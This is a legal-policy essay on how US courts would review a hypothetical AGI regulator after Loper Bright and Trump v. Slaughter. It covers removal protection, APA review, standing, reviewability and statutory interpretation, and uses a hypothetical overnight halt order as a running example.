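# Judicial review of an AGI authority after Loper Bright

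## What an AGI authority is and what judicial review does

An AGI authority is a hypothetical public body with power to license, inspect, halt or run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a public body acted within the law and gave adequate reasons. Several proposals would shield an AGI authority from elected politicians, which would leave courts as the obvious remaining check. That check may be too weak, since judges see only the cases that somebody brings and few of them know much about AI, or so strong that judges, who are also unelected, end up making AI policy.

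The United States has no AGI authority, so the evidence on how courts would treat one comes from older regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, from courts abroad, and from the first legal disputes over AI.

### Four powers, and the case for insulating them

A licensing body requires companies to get permission before they release a model. The best-known American proposal is a 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published by Blumenthal's office. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an "independent oversight body" and maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants, which is the inspection power. A later bill from the same senators would require developers to submit systems for testing before deployment and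 penalize those who refuse, as MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. An authority with the power to halt could go further and order a company to withdraw a model that customers already use. In the most ambitious version, a public laboratory would build and run the strongest systems.

An agency is insulated if an elected president or minister cannot dismiss its leaders at will. The usual American form was a board of commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only "for cause", meaning misconduct or serious failure in the job. Congress gave that protection to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, to shield it from what the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called "volatile political headwinds".

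An AI regulator could face strong pressure not to act. It might have to stop a popular and profitable product because of a harm that has not happened yet, and an official who can lose the job over that decision has a strong reason to wait. Wilf-Townsend (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, also worries about favouritism in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*. The industry may settle into a handful of "national champion" companies with large government contracts, and a president with direct control of their regulator could punish one and reward another. Wilf-Townsend notes that industry leaders repeatedly endorsed an independent body before Congress in 2023. Independence from the president does not prevent capture by the industry, so the two senators proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the staff.

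The objection to all this is democratic. Engineers can measure what a model does, but deciding how safe is safe enough is a political choice, as Freedman argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. (Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems, and so has a stake in who does the measuring.) If voters cannot remove the officials who make that choice, or anyone with the power to remove them, some other institution must be able to block their decisions. Congress can hold hearings, cut a budget or rewrite the statute, but it acts slowly and often not at all. A court has to rule when someone with standing sues. It can cancel the decision, and it normally publishes its reasons.

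### What a reviewing court asks

Most challenges to federal regulators rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which sets the default rules for how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. How the APA classifies a decision determines what procedures the agency owed people before making it.

An agency is, roughly, any federal authority other than Congress, the courts and the president in person. Both a commission whose members are protected from removal and a department under a cabinet secretary count. A rule applies to the future and usually covers a whole class of people, such as a requirement that every model above some amount of training computation pass a given set of tests. Before most rules can bind anyone, the agency has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. An order settles a particular matter, such as whether to grant,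 refuse or suspend one company's licence.

The APA requires little more than a brief explanation for an agency's order, unless Congress has required a trial-like hearing in the particular statute. A company that already holds a licence has somewhat more protection. The agency must normally give it written notice and a chance to correct the problem before moving to suspend the licence, unless the company broke the rules wilfully or public safety requires otherwise. The public safety exception would matter a great deal for an AGI authority.

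The administrative record is the set of documents the agency had before it when it made its decision. A reviewing court normally considers only that record and hears no new witnesses. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so government lawyers cannot defend it with better arguments they thought of afterwards. A memo an engineer wrote the night before a halt therefore counts for more than anything the same engineer could tell a judge a month later.

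With the record in hand, the court works through a short list of questions:

- **Legal authority.** Did Congress give the agency power to do this? Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means.
- **Procedure.** Did the agency take the steps that the APA and its own statute require, such as notice, comment or a hearing?
- **Reasoned decision.** Did the agency consider the relevant factors and explain its choice? Lawyers call this arbitrary-and-capricious review.

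The court does not decide whether the model is in fact dangerous, so a judge may have to uphold a halt that seems foolish or cancel one that seems wise. If the court cancels a halt (the legal word is vacatur) because of a fault in the agency's procedure or reasons, the agency can usually fix the fault and reach the same result again. Courts hold an agency to its legal limits and make it explain its decisions, which is a real form of accountability but a much narrower one than the power to vote somebody out.

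### How *Trump v. Slaughter* changed the premise

Everything above assumes that Congress can protect the leaders of a powerful agency from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot do this for the FTC. President Trump had fired two of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He named no misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), where the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection. The 2026 decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had reasoned that FTC commissioners wielded no executive power and so needed to answer only to Congress and the courts. Proposals for an insulated AGI authority would create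 nearly the same arrangement.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency and vests "the executive Power" in one person. He reasoned that nobody can execute the laws alone, so the president needs officers, who use the president's power and not their own. A president who cannot dismiss them cannot answer for what they do, and voters have no way to tell whom to blame. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability", Roberts wrote, repeating a line from a 2010 case. He also doubted that commissioners protected from dismissal were ever above politics. He thought officials free of the president tend to become more obedient to Congress.

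Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), they pointed out that no provision of the Constitution mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. They also predicted "chaos" over which officials the ruling covers. That prediction has some force, since the majority declined to define the outer bounds of executive power. There is little doubt about the core cases, though. Roberts considered the FTC an easy case because it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court.

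An AGI authority with enforcement powers would do all three. A testing threshold is a binding rule, a refused licence or a halt is an in-house decision, and the authority would presumably sue a company that ignored a halt. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect the members of any commission with powers like these. The National Law Review reports that the dissenters listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the body people most often hold up as a model for AI, among the agencies at risk.

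Congress could write for-cause protection into an AI statute anyway, but this seems unwise. When the Supreme Court found such protection unconstitutional in earlier statutes, it struck out the removal clause and left the rest of the agency intact, a practice Roberts recalled in a footnote. The authority would probably lose its independence but keep all its powers, an arrangement Congress might never have voted for. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the same worry about existing agencies in a concurrence.

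The one exception so far is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day by five votes to four, the Supreme Court left the Fed's governors protected from removal at will because the First and Second Banks of the United States had also been free of presidential control. An AI regulator has no such historical predecessor, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the two rulings together as a hint that the Court may look for one.

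The accountability objection, in its original form, no longer fits a federal AGI authority, because voters choose the president and the president can fire whoever runs it. The objection still applies in countries whose constitutions allow insulated regulators. In the United States, the fear is now that a president might use the authority's power to halt against a company out of favour, or decline to use it against a friend. Courts, which under the old design substituted for a missing electoral check, would now have to restrain an elected official who fully controls the agency and can correctly say that the voters put him there.

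### What insulation can remain

Some shelter from politics is still possible, though none of it amounts to the old kind.

Congress can keep a multimember commission and make it hard for any one faction to use. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority rules, which would require at least one minority vote on a board with seats for both parties. The Senate must confirm the members, so if a president empties the board, the Senate can deny it a quorum by refusing to confirm replacements.

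These devices can stop a president from forcing a halt through, but they cannot bring about a halt he does not want, since he can fire the members who favour it and the quorum rule then keeps the rest from acting. The arrangement should appeal to someone who mainly fears political harassment of AI companies, but not to someone who fears that a dangerous model will stay on the market. It is also slow, as the Congressional Research Service warns, and an authority that needs five signatures but has three members cannot act in an emergency.

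A second possibility is to separate investigation from enforcement. The Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between the power to go to court and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress might therefore keep leaders protected from removal. How far this goes is uncertain, and according to the National Law Review the space "appears narrow". Inspectors who can compel a company to open its systems are carrying out a law against a private party, which is close to how Roberts described executive power. The ruling also doesn't settle the status of a public laboratory that ran its own models and regulated nobody, which is even harder to classify.

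Freedman would have accredited private testers do the measuring and leave the decision to halt with the government. Wilf-Townsend also favours outside auditors, as a "partial buffer", but concedes that they can fail badly. In a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and monitored them better, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Good auditors would give judges and everyone else facts that did not come from the White House, but they could not make a president wait for those facts.

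The last option is the states. Article II governs only the federal executive, so a state legislature may protect its own regulators as far as the state constitution allows. Almost every state began with a governor who could act only with the consent of a council, an arrangement the federal framers deliberately rejected. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most capable models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which falls well short of a power to license or halt models. Federal law can also displace state law, and Lawfare reports that the FTC, now under presidential control, has asserted that federal law displaces some state AI laws. The APA does not apply to state agencies, so a challenge to one would usually be brought under that state's administrative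 law.

### The example order

Suppose Congress creates a federal AGI authority whose leaders the president can dismiss under *Slaughter*. The statute lets the authority prohibit any model posing "an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" but does not define those words. One evening, the authority finishes testing a company's new model, and some of the results are classified. Overnight, it orders the company to halt the model immediately. It tells the company its conclusion but shares only the unclassified results.

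This is the example order. Under the APA, it is an order and not a rule because it settles one company's case, and its record is whatever the authority had on file that night. The company will argue that Congress did not delegate a decision this large in six vague words, that it had no chance to present its side, and that the test results, some of which it will not have seen, do not support the authority's conclusion. It will also ask a judge to suspend the order within days, because a rival may take its customers before the case ends. The government will answer that if the testers are right, suspending the order for even a week could do damage that no later judgment can repair.

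Much of this has already happened. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disabled its two most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after launching them. The US government had ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) judged that the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a reported way around the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Wilf-Townsend observes that outsiders had to choose between evidence they could not see and a rebuttal from an interested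 party.

DW reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. A settlement like this leaves a judge very little to rule on, and a company that needs its regulator's goodwill for its next model has good reason to settle rather than sue.

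## Who can sue and which decisions a court can hear

A company that receives the example order can file suit the next morning, and no judge will doubt its right to sue. A citizen who thinks the authority should have halted some other model will probably lose before the court considers any test results. The difference comes from threshold rules, some in the Constitution and some in the APA, which a court applies before it considers the agency's legal power, procedure or reasons.

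### Standing

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring the plaintiff to have standing. The plaintiff must have a real and personal injury that has happened or probably soon will. The defendant's conduct must be the likely cause, and a court order must be likely to help. The halted company easily meets these requirements, since it is losing sales because of the order and could sell again if a judge cancelled it.

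People who want tighter regulation of somebody else have a much harder time establishing standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a rule that excused American-funded projects abroad from a duty to consult about endangered species. Two of the group's members had travelled to see the animals and hoped to return some day, but they had no definite plans, so the Court found no imminent injury.

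*Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is closer to what a critic of an AI approval would face. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had loosened its safety conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone, and doctors who neither prescribed nor used the drug sued to restore them. The doctors expected to see more patients with complications, which would take up their time and might force them to take part in abortions against their conscience. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing to sue, because federal law already protected their consciences and the other harms were too speculative and remote. By the same logic, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote, an emergency doctor cannot challenge a higher speed limit because more crash victims will arrive. A hospital manager who expects more cyberattacks after the authority approves a model is in much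 the same position, except that the harm also depends on what hackers choose to do.

Campaign groups face the same obstacle. Kavanaugh wrote that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing", so a nonprofit could not sue merely because it had paid to test an approved model. It would not gain standing by showing that nobody else could bring the case either, because the Court considers some disputes a matter for the political process.

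An AI catastrophe would injure nearly everybody, but a concrete harm can be grounds to sue even if many people share it. It would be harder to show that the harm is likely. Perhaps the most generous precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), where the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge exemptions for an ozone-destroying pesticide. By one estimate, the exemptions gave each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so the exemptions would probably give two or three of them skin cancer.

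That arithmetic does not work for a global catastrophe. If an approved model has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing one, it will almost certainly hurt none of the members, and otherwise it will hurt them all. A larger membership therefore does not raise the odds that at least one member is hurt. The 1 in 200,000 figure would also be closer to a guess than the cancer estimate was. Even a danger that both sides accept may not be enough for standing. After the mifepristone ruling, a Maryland judge dismissed a suit seeking tighter control of antimicrobials in livestock, even though, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Stand by Your Case*, all the parties agreed that rampant use could breed resistant bacteria.

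A rival developer might have standing to challenge an approval, because the Court recognizes that lax regulation of one business can injure its competitors, suppliers or customers. The APA also requires that the plaintiff's interest at least arguably be one the statute protects, and a court might decide that Congress wrote an AI safety law to protect the public and not rival companies. If the rival met both requirements, a company mainly interested in gaining market share would be making the case against a dangerous model.

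### Final decisions and deadlines

The APA normally allows review only of "final agency action". The agency must have finished deciding, and its decision must have legal consequences. A halt or a formal licence qualifies. A draft test report does not, and an official's phone call urging a company to delay a launch probably doesn't either, even if the company complies. If the statute lets developers release a model unless the authority objects within 30 days, the authority's silence permits the release but leaves opponents with no document to challenge.

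The default deadline for suing is six years, and the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) that it starts when the agency's final action injures the particular plaintiff. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, had joined a challenge in 2021 to a 2011 rule capping the fees merchants pay on debit card transactions. The Court ruled six to three that the truck stop was in time. A developer founded in 2036 could therefore challenge a testing threshold set in 2028. The deadline never starts for citizens who never suffer a qualifying injury, but they still cannot sue.

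Congress can change this by writing a deadline that runs from the date of the rule, as it has in many other statutes. The Court noted that if the agency later enforced the rule against a regulated party, that party could still generally argue that the rule exceeded the agency's powers.

### Decisions the law leaves to the agency

The APA bars judicial review of action "committed to agency discretion by law". Courts treat this as a narrow exception for statutes so open-ended that a judge has "no law to apply", but it covers much of a safety agency's potential inaction.

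In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas had sentenced to die by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the drugs, because nobody had tested them for that use. The FDA declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to weigh each violation against its budget, priorities and chances of winning, and that it knows those things better than a judge. An agency that does nothing is also not using force against anyone's liberty or property, which courts usually protect.

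That last reason does support the asymmetry. A halt burdens one company, which may be unpopular and whose employees have few votes, while a lax decision puts the electorate at risk. The defence is weaker for a catastrophe, because elections correct mistakes only after voters have seen them. Officials' own incentives may offset the asymmetry. Economists have long accused the FDA of excessive caution, because approving a harmful drug causes a scandal and delaying a useful one usually does not. An AI authority under the same pressure might order halts too readily, and lawsuits by companies would help correct that. If the authority is instead under pressure to be lenient, because the models are popular and profitable, those lawsuits would make it more lenient still.

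The presumption gives way if Congress has told the agency when to act. *Heckler* distinguished an earlier case about a union election, where the statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue if he found probable cause of a violation. The Court also left open whether courts could review a policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it amounts to abdication. A president's announcement that the authority would never halt anything might qualify, but an unannounced policy with the same effect would be harder to prove. Justice William Brennan added that the presumption would not protect a refusal to act made in return for a bribe. That helps a little with the fear that a president will spare a favoured company, but somebody with standing would still have to prove the bribe.

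A statute's wording can prevent courts from reviewing an agency's actions as well as its failures to act. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a covert technician whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) dismissed after he told a security officer he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone "whenever he shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" for the national interest. Those words made dismissal depend on what the director thought, and the Supreme Court saw no way to test that short of cross-examining him. The Court ruled out APA review but let the technician's constitutional claims proceed.

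The statute behind the example order covers a model "posing" an unreasonable risk, which gives a judge a standard to apply. If Congress had instead written "any model the director deems to pose" such a risk, the government would cite *Webster* to argue against review. The company would reply that *Webster* also relied on the CIA's special need for trustworthy staff. It might win, but the added words would make its easiest claim doubtful.

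Congress can also bar review outright. Courts look for clear evidence that it meant to do so, and for even clearer evidence that it meant to bar constitutional claims. Such bars are fairly common in security law. The Export Control Reform Act, the likely basis for the June 2026 order to Anthropic, exempts decisions made under it from APA review. The procurement statute that the Pentagon used against Anthropic also restricts review.

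### When the president decides

Under *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the president is not an "agency" under the APA. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Department counted military personnel overseas. The Supreme Court held that the Commerce Secretary's report was not final because the president could revise it, and that the APA did not cover the president's own step because Congress had not expressly included him. An AI statute under which the authority recommends and the president orders would create the same arrangement. Kovacs notes in *Constraining the Statutory President* that a president using powers granted by Congress is not bound by the APA's duties to give notice, hear comments and explain decisions.

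Constitutional claims remain available, as does a narrow claim that an official acted without any legal power, but both are poor substitutes. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which concerned the closing of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia, the Court held that not every claim that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is a constitutional claim.

Congress could instead give the power to the authority, as in the example, and the president could then instruct it to issue the halt. Appeals courts disagree about whether an agency's action can be arbitrary when the president ordered it. President Biden ordered a $15 minimum wage for federal contractors, and the Labor Department wrote a rule to carry it out. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held in 2024 that the department violated the APA by failing to consider alternatives to $15. The majority feared that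 presidents could otherwise protect any rule from this kind of review "with the single stroke of an executive pen". The dissenting judge thought an agency cannot be arbitrary for obeying a binding order, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had taken a similar view in a 2012 case about research funding.

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Nebraska v. Su* (2025), proposes asking whom Congress entrusted with the decision. If Congress chose the president, *Franklin* applies. If it chose the agency, the agency must justify the result even when the president dictated it. This seems the better rule, and *Slaughter* makes it more important, because an authority whose leaders the president can dismiss will rarely refuse an instruction. Without the rule, the authority could justify a halt by citing only the president's instruction.

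### A halt, an approval and a training run

The rules bite very differently on three decisions an AGI authority might make.

| | Halt of a private model | Approval of a private model | The government's own training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to have standing | The developer, immediately | Perhaps a rival; rarely a member of the public | Perhaps neighbours of the data centre |
| Final agency action | Yes | Yes for a licence, doubtful for silence | Doubtful |
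| Standard for a judge to apply | "Unreasonable risk" | The licensing criteria, if Congress wrote any | None, unless Congress set conditions for training |

A public laboratory that trains a powerful model gives no order to anyone. Its managers buy chips, hire staff and start a program, and courts are reluctant to supervise how an agency runs its own operations. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a judge can force an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a discrete step, and so declined to oversee how officials protected federal land from off-road vehicles. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Biber, 2008) calls the case law on agency inaction "often doctrinally incoherent", so a clever plaintiff might still get a case heard.

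Neighbours could sue over exhaust from the laboratory's generators or its use of water. Their injuries are ordinary and a court could hear the case, but it would be about air and water permits, and the danger that the model might escape control would probably never come up. If the government ends up running the strongest systems, as the most ambitious proposals intend, the riskiest decisions would also be the least exposed to judicial review.

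### Routes for everyone else

States have sometimes established standing where citizens could not. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts owned coastline threatened by rising seas, and Congress had given it a right to contest the refusal. The Supreme Court found standing by five votes to four and ordered the EPA to justify its refusal under the statute. The case also shows how a state can avoid *Heckler*, since Massachusetts had asked for a rule rather than enforcement against a particular carmaker. A state worried about AI would do better to petition for a testing threshold than to demand that the authority halt one model.

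A state would still need an injury. It would have a decent case if an AI agent had already broken into its hospital network, but not if it only feared losing control of AI in general. The Court has also become less receptive to suits by states. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states lacked standing to sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants. *"Special Solicitude" or "Special Hostility?"* (Myers and Smith, 2024) examines the record in environmental cases since 2007.

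Procedural rights make it easier to establish standing, but a plaintiff still needs a concrete interest. *Lujan* gave the example of someone living beside the site of a proposed dam, who can sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would stop the dam, even if the dam is years from completion. The neighbour's home provides the concrete interest. Congress could require a published safety assessment before every approval, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the assessment protects a concrete interest of their own, and no one in particular is exposed to an AI model the way the neighbour is exposed to the dam.

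Citizen-suit clauses grant the broadest right to sue, at least on paper. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue over violations, but the Supreme Court held in *Lujan* that plaintiffs still had to show an injury, because Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal right for everyone. The law professor Cass Sunstein objected in *What's Standing After Lujan* (1992) that nothing in Article III's history prevents Congress from letting citizens sue. The Court has not moved toward his view in the three decades since.

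Some licensing statutes let outsiders join the agency's own hearing as parties, which gets their evidence into the administrative record and qualifies them under the statute to seek review. Outsiders who don't become parties can lose the right to review, as happened to the challengers to a nuclear waste licence in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Party status may still not be enough, because an agency can admit a citizen who is only worried about the outcome, while a court would require an injury before reviewing the decision.

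### What Congress could write

Within these limits, Congress could do much to have courts examine permission as closely as restriction. A statute could say that the authority "shall" suspend any model that exceeds a stated score on a stated test, which would give courts a standard to apply and rebut the *Heckler* presumption. Congress could also forbid approvals without particular findings, as it did for highways through public parks, a condition the Supreme Court enforced in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Such rules would leave the authority less flexibility, and a fixed trigger is only as good as its test, which in AI can quickly become outdated.

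A right to information might give more people standing to sue than any of the safety duties would. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because they sought information that, on their reading of the statute, a group had to disclose. If Congress ordered the authority to publish its test results and its reasons for each approval, a person who asked for them and got nothing might have an injury without needing to prove that the model was dangerous. Later cases require plaintiffs to say how lacking the information harmed them, and classified results would presumably remain unavailable. Such a suit could produce documents but not reverse the approval, though the documents may help Congress, the press or a plaintiff with a stronger claim of injury.

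The APA would cover the president's decisions only if Congress said so expressly, which *Franklin* appears to permit. Creating a reliable plaintiff is harder. A federal office that sued for stricter safety would be part of the executive branch, and the president could dismiss its head. Congress could instead offer private people a share of the penalties for suing over a developer's violations, as it does for fraud against the government. The Court has accepted that such plaintiffs have standing, but whether they take too much power from the president is contested. They would also be suing the developer, not the authority.

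Article III's standing requirements do not bind state courts. A state that created its own AI regulator could, if its constitution allowed, let any resident challenge an approval without having to show an injury.

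## How courts read an agency's powers after Loper Bright

Once a company with standing has a final order to challenge, a judge must decide what Congress allowed the agency to do. Statutes on AI will often leave that unclear, because legislators write them before anyone knows what the next models can do. For forty years, federal judges usually accepted the agency's answer to a question the statute left open. Since June 2024 they have had to decide for themselves, unless Congress gave the choice to the agency. An AGI authority's freedom would depend largely on how broadly judges read that exception.

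### Chevron's two steps

Chevron deference takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution, but did not make clear whether that meant a whole plant or each machine inside it. The EPA let states treat the whole plant as the source, so a company could install a dirtier machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

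The Supreme Court told judges to proceed in two steps. The judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as the text and its context, to find out whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the agency's opinion made no difference. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge then asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible. Judges had to accept a permissible reading even when they preferred another, and the EPA won on that basis.

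The Court assumed that Congress would rather leave gaps to the agency it had put in charge, because agencies know the subject and answer to an elected president. An agency could also switch from one permissible reading to another when a new administration arrived. Merrill (2024), a Columbia law professor, recounts in *The Demise of Deference* that conservatives first welcomed the doctrine because it seemed to help deregulation under President Reagan, then turned against it after President Obama's agencies used it to advance their own policies.

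In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the Supreme Court largely reserved Chevron deference for rules that had gone through notice and comment and for formal, trial-like decisions. The example order, an overnight halt, is neither, so it would probably not have earned deference even under Chevron. The loss of Chevron matters more for the authority's general rules, such as testing thresholds and licensing criteria. Before *Loper Bright*, the Court also withheld deference on questions of vast economic or political significance, an exception that grew into the major questions doctrine.

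### What replaced it

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a rule that made Atlantic herring boats pay for the monitors the government required them to carry. The statute did not say who should pay, and two appeals courts had deferred to the fisheries agency. Six justices overruled Chevron and sent the dispute back to the appeals courts.

Chief Justice Roberts relied on the text of the APA, which tells the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires courts to defer to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact but doesn't require deference on questions of law, and Roberts took the omission to be deliberate. He also rejected the idea that an ambiguity shows Congress meant the agency to resolve it, since many ambiguities are unintentional. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passed it. A judge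 must find that meaning, and no other reading is permissible.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, answered that the APA requires courts to decide legal questions but doesn't say how much weight to give the agency's view, and that judges before 1946 had sometimes deferred. Her best example was a 1944 case in which the Supreme Court accepted a labour board's view that newsboys were "employees". Roberts regarded that as deference about how a broad term applied to particular facts. Kagan replied that anyone who decides whether newsboys are employees is deciding what "employee" means. An AGI authority would often face the same dispute. If it had to decide whether a model with certain test results poses "an unreasonable risk", it would probably treat that as a question of fact, while the company would probably call it a question of law. The company would have a better chance of winning if the judge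 treated it as a question of law.

Courts still give an agency's opinion some weight. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the amount depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Roberts kept this rule and added that an agency's view may be especially informative if it rests on facts within its expertise, and especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has held to it since. A definition of "unreasonable risk" that the authority published in its first year, after public comment, would therefore carry more weight than one that first appeared in an overnight halt or changed with each president.

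*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) found that some lower court judges treat Skidmore as optional and others as obligatory, while a few have used it against an agency that departed from its past practice. Under a separate rule that survives Loper Bright, courts can defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulations. *Loper Bright in Action* (Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, 2025) quotes an October 2024 federal appeals court opinion noting that the Supreme Court never said it had overruled that rule. An authority that set out its tests in a detailed regulation might therefore get more leeway in interpreting the regulation than in interpreting the statute.

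### Older rulings

Judges had upheld thousands of agency readings under Chevron, and Roberts said the Court was not calling those cases into question. Rulings that a specific agency action was lawful keep the normal protection of precedent, and reliance on Chevron is not by itself a sufficient reason to overturn one.

The Court's passage on precedent is hard to apply because many courts that upheld agency readings under Chevron never said what the statute meant, only that the agency's reading was reasonable. At oral argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether litigants could therefore come back and argue for the best reading. Sohoni (2025), in *Chevron's Legacy*, calls the passage "odd" for the same reason. Judges already disagree about it. When a Ninth Circuit panel declined to revisit an older ruling in *Lopez v. Bondi*, Judge Patrick Bumatay objected that the ruling was irreconcilable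 with *Loper Bright*, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favours limits on agencies. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, examined two decades of regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under Chevron and found that agencies seldom reversed their readings afterwards. They conclude that courts would cause more instability by reopening those rulings than agencies did by changing their readings.

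No court would yet have interpreted a new AI statute. Earlier rulings could still apply if Congress gave the power to an existing agency under an existing law, or used a phrase that courts had already interpreted, such as "unreasonable risk" in the Toxic Substances Control Act.

### When Congress gives the agency the choice

Two paragraphs of *Loper Bright* matter more to an AGI authority than the rest of the opinion. Roberts wrote that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress authorized the agency to exercise discretion, and he described three ways in which Congress does so:

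- **It lets the agency define a term.** One of his examples comes from nuclear law, which requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines that phrase by regulation.
- **It lets the agency fill in the details** of a scheme whose outline is in the statute.
- **It uses a flexible word**, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

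In all of these cases the judge still interprets the statute independently, but concludes that it leaves the choice to the agency. The judge then determines the limits of that authority and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Roman Martinez, a lawyer for the fishing companies, gave an example at the argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), the companion case. If a statute lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency chooses the colour, but a court decides whether pink counts as red.

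The limits can be strict. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which Roberts cited, the statute told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court accepted that "appropriate" left the agency flexibility but ruled against it because it had refused to consider cost when making the finding. An AGI authority with power over "unreasonable" risks would probably have to consider what a halt would cost the developer and its customers, even if the statute didn't mention cost.

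Scholars disagree about how much of Chevron this brings back. Merrill thinks the answer depends on how broadly courts define delegation. A narrow definition would leave agencies only a small area of freedom, while a broad one would restore much of what they lost, including some ability to change their readings over time. He expects judges' attitudes to matter more than the legal test. Adrian Vermeule of Harvard goes further, arguing in The New Digest's *Chevron By Any Other Name* that many or even all of the old deference cases can now be relabelled as delegation cases. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, also see a resemblance to Chevron in the two paragraphs, but a weaker one.

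The opposing camp thinks this would undo the decision. As Sohoni summarizes its view, overruling Chevron must have meant something, and six justices cannot have intended to let it return under another name. The opinion itself gives this view good support, because the Court wrote that an ambiguity is not a delegation. If almost any open-ended word counts as a grant of discretion, that statement has very little effect. Judge Bumatay made a similar complaint in *Lopez*, accusing the panel of deferring to the agency instead of looking for the best reading.

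Both camps have to accept the Court's list of language that gives agencies discretion, and the fishing companies' lawyers accepted its central examples before the decision. The camps disagree about words that are vague but don't obviously invite the agency to choose a meaning. Goodwin and Holm mention "crime of child abuse" as a phrase that a court could have read as leaving room for the agency but did not. Courts might treat "dangerous" the same way.

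### Justice Kagan's question about AI

At the *Relentless* argument in January 2024, Justice Kagan asked Martinez to imagine that Congress had passed an AI bill full of delegations to an agency. She said the bill would inevitably also have gaps, because "Congress can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She asked whether Congress would want a court or the agency to fill a gap when the ordinary tools of interpretation ran out.

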